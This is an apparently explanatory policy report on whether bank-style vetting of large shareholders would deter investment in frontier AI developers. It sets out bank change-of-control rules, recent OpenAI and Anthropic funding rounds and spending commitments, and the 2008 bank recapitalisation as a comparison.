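# Whether Ownership Vetting Would Choke Capital Raising by Frontier AI Developers

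## What ownership vetting means, and the argument that it would cut off funding

Ownership vetting is a legal duty to obtain a public authority's approval before acquiring a large or influential stake in a firm. The United States and the European Union have imposed this duty on buyers of bank stakes for decades, on the reasoning that whoever controls a bank can plunder it, or ruin it at the expense of depositors and taxpayers. No comparable duty appears to cover the owners of frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

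The main objection to extending the duty to frontier developers is that an official examination might drive away some of their investors. These developers raise tens of billions of dollars at a time from cloud and chip firms, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and state-owned sovereign wealth funds. How likely an examination is to deter them depends a good deal on what counts as a large or influential stake and on what the examination involves.

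### Shares, votes and control

A company's equity is its ownership, divided into shares. Each share gives its holder a claim on profits and on whatever would remain if the company sold everything and paid its debts. To raise money, a company can create and sell new shares, which leaves every existing owner with a smaller fraction of the company.

The share of a company that new investors receive depends on its valuation. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion before the new money (*OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock*, The Business Times, 2026). Adding the new money gives a post-money valuation of $1.43 trillion, so the new investors would together own 30/1,430 of the company, or about 2.1%. Funds from the United Arab Emirates had discussed investing up to $10 billion, which would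 buy 0.7%.

Most ordinary shares also carry a vote, above all in electing the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the profits, because some companies sell non-voting shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary ones, and some give their founders shares with several votes each. A holder with more than half of the votes can choose the board, which is the clearest case of a controlling stake. Far fewer votes can be enough for control when the rest are spread among many shareholders.

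If control means the power to decide or strongly influence how a company is run, it can come from board seats, contracts and dependence as well as votes. Suppose a pension fund owns 8% of a developer and a cloud firm owns 4%, but the cloud firm has a director on the board and supplies most of the developer's computing. The cloud firm probably has more say. It is a strategic investor, one that is also a supplier, customer or partner of the company. The pension fund is a passive investor, with no board seat, veto or special information rights, and invests only for a return.

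### How banking authorities vet an owner

Under the US Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, an investor must notify a federal supervisor before acquiring control of a bank. *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) staff manual, sets out the steps. Control means the power to direct the bank's management or policies, or to vote at least 25% of any class of its voting shares. The FDIC also presumes control at 10% if the bank has registered its securities under the Securities Exchange Act, as listed companies do, or if no other shareholder votes a larger percentage of that class. An investor may contest the presumption and may propose a passivity agreement, a promise to stay out of the bank's affairs.

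Splitting a stake among allies does not avoid the threshold. The FDIC presumes that close relatives, companies under common control and parties to a voting agreement are acting together. It also presumes that buying options or convertible securities amounts to buying the voting shares.

The investor then submits a notice explaining the purpose and terms of the purchase and any plan to liquidate the bank, sell its assets, merge it or change its strategy. Each person named in the notice supplies a biographical and financial report and a fingerprint card for the FBI. Once the FDIC accepts the notice as substantially complete, it has 60 days to act. It can add 30 days at its discretion, then extend the review twice more by up to 45 days each for reasons listed in the statute, for a maximum of 180 days. If the FDIC doesn't act by the deadline, the purchase is approved automatically. The 180 days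 don't include the time the investor spends getting the notice accepted.

The Federal Reserve, which applies the same act to other banks and to bank holding companies, looks for anticompetitive combinations, inadequate financial support and unsuitable management. It commits to blocking transactions likely to cause serious harm and otherwise to minimizing delays to private deals. A rejected investor is told why in writing and may request a hearing.

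European law sets a somewhat lower threshold. An investor in a euro-area bank needs clearance for 10% of the capital or voting rights, and for any smaller stake that brings significant influence, such as a board representative or a veto over the bank's decisions (ECB Banking Supervision, *What is a qualifying holding?*, 2026). The investor must notify again before going above 20%, 30% or 50%, although a member state may use one third instead of 30%. The European Central Bank usually decides within 60 working days, about twelve weeks, and can take up to 30 more working days if it needs further documents.

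It applies five criteria:

- the investor's reputation, including integrity and competence
- the suitability of the managers who would run the bank afterwards
- the investor's financial soundness
- the bank's continued compliance with capital and governance rules
- the source of the funds and any risk of money laundering or terrorist financing

The ECB then approves the purchase, approves it with conditions, or opposes it and gives reasons. The investor can appeal. An investor who buys without giving notice may lose its voting rights.

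Supervisors often call this kind of examination a fit-and-proper test. For an AI developer, the natural criteria would be an investor's integrity, source of funds, financial soundness and conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest would matter because many investors in these companies are also their suppliers or competitors.

### The example rule

The calculations in this report use an illustrative rule. An investor must get a public authority's approval before acquiring 10% or more of the votes in a frontier AI developer, or a stake of any size that carries a board seat, a veto or access to non-public technical information. No legislator has proposed the rule in these words.

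The 10% figure and the triggers for board seats and vetoes come from bank law. The trigger for technical information does not, but it is similar to one already used in US reviews of foreign investment. The example rule is stricter than the American presumption because it applies at 10% even if a private company has a larger shareholder. It is looser than the European rule, which would require approval for an investor with 12% of the capital and no votes. The example rule would require approval for that investor only if the stake came with one of the listed rights.

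At current valuations, the listed rights matter more than the percentage threshold. If votes were proportional to shares, reaching 10% of OpenAI at a $1.43 trillion valuation would cost $143 billion, more than the $122 billion the company raised from all its investors in March 2026. The Emirati funds' $10 billion would amount to about 0.7%, far below the threshold, but a fund that also received a board seat would need approval.

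### What the law requires of owners in December 2026

No current US law appears to require investors to pass a general test before becoming large owners of a frontier developer. Antitrust agencies review large share purchases for their effect on competition. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign buyers for national security risks, though some are exempt. Holders of more than 5% of a listed company must disclose their stake but don't need permission to hold it. An American buyer with a fraud conviction, or with money of unknown origin, could therefore acquire 15% of a private developer without having to satisfy any official about either, provided the purchase raised no competition problem. The company could refuse such a buyer, and most vetting now consists of companies making that decision themselves.

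Washington's newer interventions concern the release of models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces them through the summer of 2026. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration cleared a wider launch in July. The Center, a critic of the administration, calls the result a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. Even on that reading, the government is deciding when a company may release a product, not vetting its shareholders.

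The provisions reported for the AI bills of autumn 2026 likewise include no test of owners. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December 1 a Democratic co-author was reworking it, and the changes listed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) concern state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) surveys other frontier-safety bills, which include proposals to ban superintelligent systems and require a shutdown capability. Anthropic's draft bill covers testing, registered evaluators and court-ordered halts (Baker Botts,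 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

Ownership was also not the concern when licensing first came up in Congress in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation for AI, collects the proposals of that period. They include a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that would have made a license depend on a developer's risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting.

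Ownership did become an issue in 2026, mostly through plans to change who the owners are. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would give the Treasury 50% of the equity of large AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a 5% public stake in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the campaign paper of Abdul El-Sayed, now a senator-elect from Michigan, went further. It would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta divest their controlling interests in frontier developers and would fill a majority of board seats by public appointment or election.

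The proposal closest to the bank model is the National AI Charter Act from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state. Her office announced it on October 1 in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Every AI company would need a federal charter to operate, under a system based partly on national bank charters. The framework had not been introduced as a bill by the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast described its terms in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new authority. Every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. The framework would also prohibit cross-equity stakes and interlocking boards, and would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure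 and AI systems.

A flat prohibition of that kind could be harsher than vetting for the cloud and chip firms that finance developers, since vetting could still approve them. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is hard to judge how harsh the prohibition would be. Broadband Breakfast's account of the charter terms does not mention approval of individual shareholders.

### The objection, in five premises

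Nobody has put a vetting bill before Congress, so it is not surprising that the funding objection has no prominent advocate in the AI debate. The nearest published argument is the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the Sanders bill. It argues that the government's new shares would dilute existing owners, that officials would pick winners, and that innovation would slow. It does not mention investors leaving to avoid vetting. President Trump wrote in September that the kind of regulation AI executives were requesting "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), but he was speaking of strong regulation in general.

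Supporters of vetting are just as hard to name. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's charter by comparing AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, which need public permission to operate (quoted by Common Dreams in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*). She was arguing for chartering companies, not for vetting their owners. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, attacked Anthropic for warning against authoritarian governments while Abu Dhabi owns part of it. That concern might lead someone to want vetting, though Biddle's charge is one of double standards.

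The argument that ownership vetting would cut off funding for frontier AI developers is carried over from banking, where screening owners has long been in tension with attracting capital. In 2008, when banks badly needed money, the Federal Reserve eased its treatment of minority investors.

1. Developers must keep raising very large sums from outside.
2. Much of that money comes from investors whom vetting would cover.
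3. Those investors would leave, or demand a much lower price, rather than undergo examination.
4. Developers could not replace the lost money or recast it in an exempt form.
5. The loss would be harmful.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. A developer that could pay for its computing out of revenue would not be hurt much by losing investors. A rule with a high ownership threshold, under which special rights did not trigger vetting, might cover almost none of the money, but it would then also do little to screen anyone. Investors who dislike being vetted may accept it rather than miss the investment. Those who refuse could perhaps take non-voting shares and give up the board seat.

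The harm claimed in the last premise also needs its own argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. People who share that view may not see a smaller funding round as a loss.

### Three things that "choke" can mean

People who predict that vetting would choke funding may mean that it would block investments, delay them or raise the cost of capital. Evidence for one of these effects is rarely evidence for the others.

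Refusal means that the money never arrives, either because the authority turns an investor down or because the investor decides not to apply. An authority's records include rejections and perhaps withdrawn applications, but not investors who never applied, so a low rejection rate is weak evidence that a rule deters nobody. Better evidence would come from comparing who invests in similar firms with and without a vetting rule, or in the same firms before and after a change of threshold.

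Delay is easier to measure, because the time limits are public and authorities can count the days each review takes. It is harder to tell how long a developer can wait. OpenAI closed its $122 billion round in March 2026 and was negotiating the next one by the autumn. A 60-day review would have fitted easily into that interval, while the American maximum of 180 days would have filled nearly all of it. A company can file early and lose little if it has a year's cash in hand, but not if it owes a chip supplier next month.

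A higher price for capital means that investors still invest but want more of the company for each dollar. Economists call the return they demand the cost of capital. If, for illustration, vetting made investors halve their valuation of OpenAI before the new money, from $1.4 trillion to $700 billion, the company would still get its $30 billion but would give up 4.1% of itself instead of 2.1%. The same discount on the March round would have raised the share sold from 14.3% to about 25%, because that round was much larger relative to the company's value. That would be a substantial loss for existing owners, but the developer would have the same cash to spend. Prices can show whether vetting has any such effect, for instance by comparing what investors pay for covered and exempt shares in the same firm.

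## How much outside money frontier developers raise, and from whom

The first premise of the funding objection is that developers must keep raising very large sums from outside. This is much truer of some developers than others. Google and Meta pay for their AI work largely out of their own earnings, so a rule that put off new shareholders would affect them little. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has merged into his rocket and satellite company SpaceX and can draw on what SpaceX earns and raises. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company or older business to fund them. Between March 2025 and November 2026 the two announced share sales with a headline value of about $400 billion.

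### The rounds since 2025

The valuations below are post-money, except possibly OpenAI's November figure, whose basis is unclear from press reports. A dash means coverage of the round gave no valuation.

| Date | Developer | Sum | Valuation | Named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40B | $300B | SoftBank ($30B), Microsoft |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13B | $183B | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed, GIC, Qatar Investment Authority |
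| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30B | $380B | GIC, Coatue, MGX, Temasek, Qatar Investment Authority, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Early 2026 | xAI | $20B | – | Humain ($3B), Nvidia |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122B | $852B | Amazon ($50B), Nvidia ($30B), SoftBank ($30B), Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, Microsoft |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65B | $965B | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia, GIC, MGX, Temasek, Amazon ($5B), Micron, Samsung, SK hynix |
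| June 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | $86.2B | – | Public offering |
| November 2026 | OpenAI (first part of a round) | about $11B | $1.25T | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, MGX |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $117.6B | about $1.1T | Public offering, plus Google ($10B), Nvidia ($10B), AMD ($2.5B), Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft ($1B each), TSMC Partners ($0.5B) |

State investors took part in most of these rounds. GIC and Temasek belong to Singapore, the Qatar Investment Authority belongs to Qatar, and MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment firm. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round, and GIC had already invested in the $13 billion one (GIC 2026). Anthropic's announcement of the February round names four state investors but gives no amounts for them, so outsiders can't work out what fraction came from governments (Anthropic 2026).

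Nairametrics (2026) reported that Humain, a Saudi AI company, supplied $3 billion of xAI's $20 billion round and that its stake would convert into SpaceX shares. xAI's January announcement of the round also named Nvidia, its main chip supplier, as a strategic investor. SpaceX's listing raised $75 billion at first, and a total of $86.2 billion once the banks had sold the extra shares that such offerings usually hold in reserve, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*. That money also funds rockets and satellites, so not all of it should be counted as AI funding.

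### Headline sums and cash

A developer rarely receives the full announced sum at once. Business Today's *OpenAI lands historic $40 billion investment led by SoftBank* (2025) reported an immediate payment of $10 billion, with $7.5 billion from SoftBank and the rest from other investors. The other $30 billion was due by the end of the year, on condition that OpenAI became a for-profit company. Otherwise, SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion commitment to as little as $20 billion, according to Capacity's *OpenAI secures record-breaking $40bn funding via SoftBank* (2025).

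Amazon promised $50 billion of the $122 billion round but tied $35 billion of that to OpenAI either listing on the stock market or reaching artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The terms are in The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline figures are in Singapore dollars. Without the conditional $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion. OpenAI has since ruled out a listing in 2026, so Amazon can withhold the $35 billion unless the two companies agree that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence.

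Adding Anthropic's announced pledges to its closed rounds overstates the total, because some of the same money appears in both. Its February round included some of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had already pledged. In May, Anthropic (2026) counted $15 billion of earlier commitments from large cloud companies towards its $65 billion round. Google's $10 billion purchase in November also fulfilled part of an earlier pledge.

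Several pledges also depend on targets. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts Anthropic published with its prospectus and found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets.

The November offering was much closer to a cash sale. The press gave three different totals for it. Anthropic and its co-founders first sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. A private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering, brought the total to $107.3 billion, and the banks' extra shares then brought it to $119.5 billion. Of that, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from the placement (Anthropic, 2026), and the co-founders received the remaining $1.9 billion or so. The banks' fee of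 56 cents on each $83 share cost Anthropic about $0.6 billion.

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to wait up to nine months for three quarters of the money it was raising. That is longer than the 180-day maximum for an FDIC review, which is relevant to the fear that vetting would delay funding.

### When the investment comes back as purchases

Many of the largest investors also sell the developers their computing. The supplier buys shares in its customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, an arrangement usually called circular financing.

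Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for a developer's new shares and the developer orders $10 billion of chips from it. The chip maker gets its cash back, keeps the shares, and records $10 billion in sales. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, it has in effect paid $4 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. The funding is still real, because the developer gains computing power. But a supplier can afford to pay more for the shares than a pension fund could, so valuations from supplier-led rounds are a poor guide to what other investors would pay.

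OpenAI's March funding round came with orders of this kind. According to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026), OpenAI committed to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, two gigawatts on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for training, and three more gigawatts from Nvidia for running its models. Companies measure data centers by the power they draw. Anthropic made a similar deal with Amazon in April. According to the investment firm inter.capital, Amazon would invest up to $25 billion in new equity, with $5 billion paid at once, and Anthropic would in return spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

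How much of each round fits the description depends on how much of it suppliers provided. The table counts cloud and chip companies only.

| Round | Money from suppliers | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Microsoft, amount undisclosed | Under 25% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No supplier named | None disclosed |
| xAI, early 2026 | Nvidia, amount undisclosed | Undisclosed |
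| Anthropic, February 2026 | Part of Microsoft's and Nvidia's pledges | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $80B from Amazon and Nvidia, plus Microsoft | At least 66% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $15B from cloud companies, plus three memory-chip makers | At least 23% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No supplier named | None disclosed |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $26.0B from seven suppliers | 22% |

If Amazon never pays its conditional $35 billion, suppliers' share of OpenAI's March round falls to about 52%. SoftBank is harder to classify because it sells OpenAI no chips but is a partner in Stargate, the data-center venture that was to receive about $18 billion of the 2025 round. Some of SoftBank's money was therefore meant for its own project.

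The percentages measure how much of the investment could return to the investors. They don't mean that suppliers pay for the developers' computing, because the orders are far bigger than the investments. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two using the final prospectus. Broadcom invested $1 billion in November and will collect about $125 billion in rent over five years from one lease arrangement. Microsoft also invested $1 billion, and Anthropic owes it at least $47 billion through June 2033. Anthropic has to cover the difference with money from customers, lenders and other shareholders.

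### What Anthropic owes, holds and earns

Anthropic books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but it has also signed much longer contracts. Its prospectus, as amended in early November, lists total commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The rest is due later, some of it as late as 2045.

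Press counts of the total value of Anthropic's contracts range from about $800 billion to nearly $900 billion. The higher count is the company's own total of $895.4 billion, rounded, which Anthropic published only when it amended its prospectus (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). Readers of the first version had to add up individual contracts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts also grew between the two versions, including Google's, which went from $114.5 billion to $121 billion. The remaining difference probably comes from new contracts or ones that readers missed, so the company's own total is the better figure to use.

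The $895.4 billion total excludes Anthropic's plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD, for which it has fixed no dollar amounts. Including them would bring the total to between $1.04 trillion and $1.07 trillion. Some of the $895.4 billion, however, may not be firm. SpaceX accounts for up to $120.5 billion of it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was worth nearly $45 billion when SpaceX first disclosed it in May, and that either side could end it on 90 days' notice. If the enlarged contract kept that clause, Anthropic could cancel about 13% of its commitments.

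Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September to set against these bills. The November sales raised that to almost $250 billion before fees and spending. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion of it, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. So the company has spent little of its investors' money so far. The money may have served mainly as security, since a supplier that builds data centers for one customer wants to know the customer could keep paying through a bad year.

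Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. It made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third. Third-quarter expenses included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and at high prices. The much larger net losses, $66.3 billion and then $23.3 billion, came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic must record a larger liability for these notes as its shares become more valuable, but this uses no cash.

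A rough estimate of the new equity that the signed contracts require assumes, pessimistically, that revenue never rises above its third-quarter level. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Its other costs, excluding the donation charge, were about $5.5 billion. Seventeen quarters remained from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030.

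| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September 2026 | 132 |
| November share sales, before fees | 118 |
| Revenue, 17 quarters at $17.0B | 288 |
| Costs other than computing, 17 quarters at $5.5B | −94 |
| **Available for computing** | **444** |
| **Commitments due by the end of 2030** | **448** |

The two totals almost match, so even with no growth, Anthropic could pay for nearly all its commitments through 2030 without selling another share. If revenue grew by more than other costs, it would have a surplus. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters.

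Three things could upset this. Some of the November money will go to taxes on employees' shares, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). Revenue could fall. Most important, Anthropic will probably commit to more computing, as Mowshowitz expects. If payment for all the uncounted Google and AMD chips fell due by 2030 and revenue stayed flat, the gap would be $149 billion to $174 billion. To close it from sales, Anthropic's revenue would have to average 50% to 60% above the third-quarter level, assuming the extra sales added no other costs.

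The first premise was true for Anthropic until November 2026 but is doubtful for the next few years. If a vetting rule were enacted in 2027, Anthropic would already have completed its largest fundraising.

### What OpenAI expects to need

OpenAI is in a weaker position and has said so to investors. The Financial Times obtained a company presentation from July, and CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) relayed its main figures. OpenAI expected revenue to climb from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or $840 billion over the five years. It planned to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) adds $262 billion of other spending. Total spending would be $1,118 billion, and the shortfall:

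$856B + $262B − $840B = $278B

OpenAI forecasts that customers will pay for about 75% of its spending and outsiders for the other 25%, or $278 billion. If Amazon pays in full and the autumn round reaches the $20 billion at which it may close, OpenAI will have raised $142 billion of that in 2026. If Amazon withholds its $35 billion and the round stops at the $11 billion already paid in, OpenAI will have raised $98 billion. New shares, debt and suppliers' credit would have to cover the remaining $136 billion to $180 billion, or 12% to 16% of all planned spending, minus whatever cash OpenAI held at the start of 2026. OpenAI has not published a split among the three, so $180 billion is best read as a ceiling on the new equity it needs by 2030, if the forecast holds.

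The forecast may well not hold. OpenAI told investors in February that its computing figure was about $600 billion, and by July it was $856 billion, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Over roughly the same period, the expected shortfall fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion, so OpenAI had become more optimistic about revenue or other costs. The presentation related to a computing deal, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI sees burning through US$278 billion by 2030* (2026), so OpenAI wanted to persuade its readers that it could pay. If revenue came in 20% below the forecast and spending did not change, the company would need another $168 billion, roughly doubling what it still has to find.

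The money OpenAI raised in March should run out by 2028, according to its own financial model. The premise that developers must keep raising very large sums therefore holds for OpenAI, and a vetting rule could affect several of its future rounds.

### Debt and suppliers' credit

Some outside financing does not appear on a developer's share register. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. As Rijo reads the contract, Broadcom never hands over cash, and each quarter's rent becomes a debt. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion in deferred rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

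Chip leases can also bring in lenders from outside the industry. Forkast puts the borrowing behind Anthropic's leases at $71 billion. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged it through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up only to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' value, so the lenders rely more on its credit rating than on Anthropic's. This borrowing should not be added to the $895.4 billion, because Anthropic's lease payments will presumably repay it.

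OpenAI leaves much of the borrowing to its suppliers. Oracle, which builds data centers for it, raised about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt in November and said its OpenAI contract was fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. OpenAI had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion in March, which is small compared with its plans.

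Vetting OpenAI's owners would not cover people who buy Oracle's bonds, and the example rule would not cover an ordinary loan either. But debt can only partly replace equity. Lenders want shareholders' money to absorb losses first, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could lose contracted computing capacity if its partners failed to raise the money for chips. If a developer lost a large shareholder, its suppliers' lenders might also be less willing to lend.

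### Dependence on a few investors

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion, or 90%, of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March. SoftBank alone had supplied 75% of the $40 billion round in 2025, at least on paper. The remaining $12 billion in March came from many other investors, including BlackRock funds, Blackstone, Temasek, Fidelity and Sequoia, and from wealthy individuals, who put in more than $3 billion. The March round would have shrunk to $72 billion if Amazon alone had refused to undergo an examination, and to $12 billion if all three had refused.

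Anthropic's November sale depended far less on any one investor. Seven strategic investors bought the $26.0 billion placement of non-voting shares, which made up 22% of the $117.6 billion Anthropic received, with Google and Nvidia together accounting for 17%. The other 78% came from buyers in a public offering, where one fund's orders can usually replace another's. The seven paid the same $83 a share as the public buyers, so the price was not one that only a supplier would pay.

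Whether this counts for or against the funding objection depends on how developers raise money in future. Private rounds on the scale of OpenAI's in March have relied on two or three very large investments, so a rule that deterred one investor could remove much of the funding. Public offerings spread that risk across more investors. OpenAI has refused to list in 2026, so it still depends on private investors for now. Its autumn round had a wider mix of them, and investment firms such as Coatue and T. Rowe Price were in the first group to pay.

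### Two fundraisings in November 2026

OpenAI planned an autumn round of $30 billion or more to fund itself until a listing. In late September, a person involved told Bloomberg that investors were driving the demand (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026). By November, OpenAI had lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and the valuation from about $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* attributes the cuts to a fall in AI shares, which followed worries about data center spending and new obstacles to building data centers after the midterm elections.

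A change in market mood cut the target by a third to a half in about five weeks, with no vetting rule in place. Any later attempt to measure the effect of vetting will have to separate it from swings of this size.

Anthropic's offering went quite differently in the same market less than two weeks later. The company raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and priced them at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. Orders had reached nearly seven times the shares available, according to *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. At the bottom of the price range, that would be close to $400 billion of orders, with well over $300 billion unfilled. Investors order more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so much of this demand was probably not real. But if even a tenth of the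 unfilled orders was genuine, other buyers could have replaced all seven suppliers in the placement.

Anthropic had seen the same thing on a smaller scale in 2025, when a $5 billion fundraising grew to $13 billion. Weber and Renbarger (2025) judge in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that it could have been larger still. A developer with that many willing investors can lose some to ownership vetting and still raise enough. OpenAI was in a weaker position in November, because the $10 billion that the Emirati funds had discussed would be a third of a $30 billion round and half of a $20 billion one.

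## How far the rescue of banks in 2008 and 2009 is a guide

The funding objection's third premise is that investors would leave or pay much less rather than undergo examination. The bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 seem to support it. Banks were losing money faster than they could earn it back. Private equity funds, which pool money from large investors to buy stakes in companies, had cash to invest, but US rules limited how much of a bank they could own without becoming subject to banking law themselves. On September 22, 2008, a week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve relaxed those limits.

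Whether this helps the objection depends on what the funds had been avoiding, and on whether they bought more once the limits changed.

### How much banks lost and raised

A bank's equity absorbs its losses, so a bank that writes down bad loans must find new capital or lend less. By January 26, 2009, banks worldwide had written down $792 billion and raised $826 billion, according to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report Market Update* (2009). Governments supplied $380 billion of the new capital, which leaves $446 billion from private investors. The IMF thought banks had kept pace with their losses mainly because of the public money, which came in the last quarter of 2008.

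Later counts are higher, partly because the losses continued and partly because they cover different institutions. In *The financial sector under stress*, the BIS, a bank for central banks, put the announced losses of large international banks at about $1,032 billion from the third quarter of 2007 to the first quarter of 2009. By September 2009 the IMF counted $1.3 trillion in recognized bank writedowns. Acharya, Gujral and colleagues put credit losses for all financial institutions at $1.73 trillion to the end of 2009, against $1.45 trillion in new capital. They say governments funded a substantial part of that capital in late 2008. The IMF's January figures are the most useful here because they separate public from private money.

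On October 14, 2008, the US Treasury set up a program to buy bank capital and allocated $250 billion to it, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Treasury mostly bought preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares for dividends, and had invested $177.5 billion by the end of the year. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016) reports that the Treasury had received $226.7 billion back, almost $22 billion more than it paid out, so it had paid about $205 billion in total to 707 institutions.

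In early 2009 supervisors tested whether the 19 largest US bank groups could survive a deeper recession than forecasters expected. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the Federal Reserve estimated that these firms could lose $599 billion over two years. Ten of the 19 needed a total of $185 billion more capital as of the end of 2008. Asset sales, exchanges of one kind of share for another and good first-quarter results had already covered $110 billion of that. The ten firms had to raise the remaining $75 billion by early November.

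The table sets these figures beside the AI totals for 2026.

| Item | Period | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bank writedowns, worldwide | Mid-2007 to January 2009 | 792 |
| New bank capital from private investors, worldwide | Mid-2007 to January 2009 | 446 |
| New bank capital from governments, worldwide | Mid-2007 to January 2009 | 380 |
| US Treasury purchases of bank capital (partly included in the row above) | From October 2008 | About 205 |
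| Capital that ten US banks still needed after the stress test | May to November 2009 | 75 |
| Share sales announced by OpenAI and Anthropic | January to November 2026 | 346 |
| Anthropic's November share sales alone | November 2026 | 118 |

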